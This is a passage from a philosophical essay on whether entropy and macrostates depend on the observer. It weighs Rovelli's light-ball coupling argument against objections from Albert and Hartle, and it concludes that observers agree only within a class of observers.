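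Rovelli replaces the paint with a physical interaction. He adds very light balls, one for every possible group of the original balls, and each light ball feels a force only from its own group. One of them therefore responds to the yellow group and another to the red. He conjectures that every sufficiently complex system contains some part for which the rest obeys the second law. The low entropy of our past might then be due to the way we interact with the universe, just as the nightly motion of the stars is due to the Earth's rotation. In *The layers that build up the notion of time* (2021), he calls this possibility "speculative but intriguing". He denies that it makes entropy subjective.

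If Rovelli is right, two observers could have macrostates that don't match at all, and measuring more precisely would not make them match. He responds to the objection that the variables people use are the natural ones by saying that "natural" too often means whatever we are used to.

Albert objected that nature has only a few fundamental forces, far fewer than the light balls require. Rovelli replied that a few forces allow countless channels. Human eyes, for example, reduce the spectrum of visible light to three numbers, and a radio picks out a single band.

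This doesn't fully answer Albert. Specifying which particular balls a light ball must respond to takes one bit per ball. The force on the light ball that tracks the yellow group therefore contains a complete record of which half each ball was in at noon. Real forces act on all electrons alike, and an eye selects light by its frequency, not by which photons were in a certain place at noon. So the existence of eyes and radios gives little support to couplings as peculiar as those in the example.

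The physicist Jim Hartle similarly objected that our variables are averages of conserved quantities over regions of space and time. Rovelli answered that such averages still carry a great deal of information, so many different choices are possible. That seems right, but observers who choose different averages have much more in common than the yellow and red light balls do.

Rovelli's account also narrows the range of possible observers. He says we belong to such an unusual part of the universe because memory, evolution and learning all need rising entropy. Only parts of the world with a suitable coupling can contain anything that forms concepts. But he thinks there may be many such parts, and his argument doesn't show that observers in all of them would use the same variables.

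### Agreement within a class

The reply from shared limits therefore works for observers who interact with a system through ordinary local forces, respond to similar averages, have no lasting record of its details and can't reverse its motion. It also works only over a certain range of times. For a gas in a sealed flask, enough time must pass for collisions to scramble the details and for any differences in pressure to even out, but not so much that a lot of gas leaks out. These observers can then get nearly all the information they could use from the energy, volume and amount of gas, though their goals may still lead them to ignore some of it.

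Balian argues that, within these limits, statistical physics leads to "a reduced description that no longer involves the observer". This happens when a few variables change much more slowly than the others and their future values can be predicted from their present ones alone. The observer's ignorance then no longer noticeably affects the results, even though the derivation used it.

Agreement within a class of observers is weaker than Wentworth's original claim that there are natural abstractions independent of any observer. How much weaker depends on the system. The quantum limit brings even observers with perfect instruments into the class for air molecules almost immediately. But the class for a safe's combination excludes the owner while the owner remembers it, and the class for the spins in a crystal of adamantane excludes anyone with a radio transmitter and the right sequence of pulses,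 at least for the first few scrambling times.
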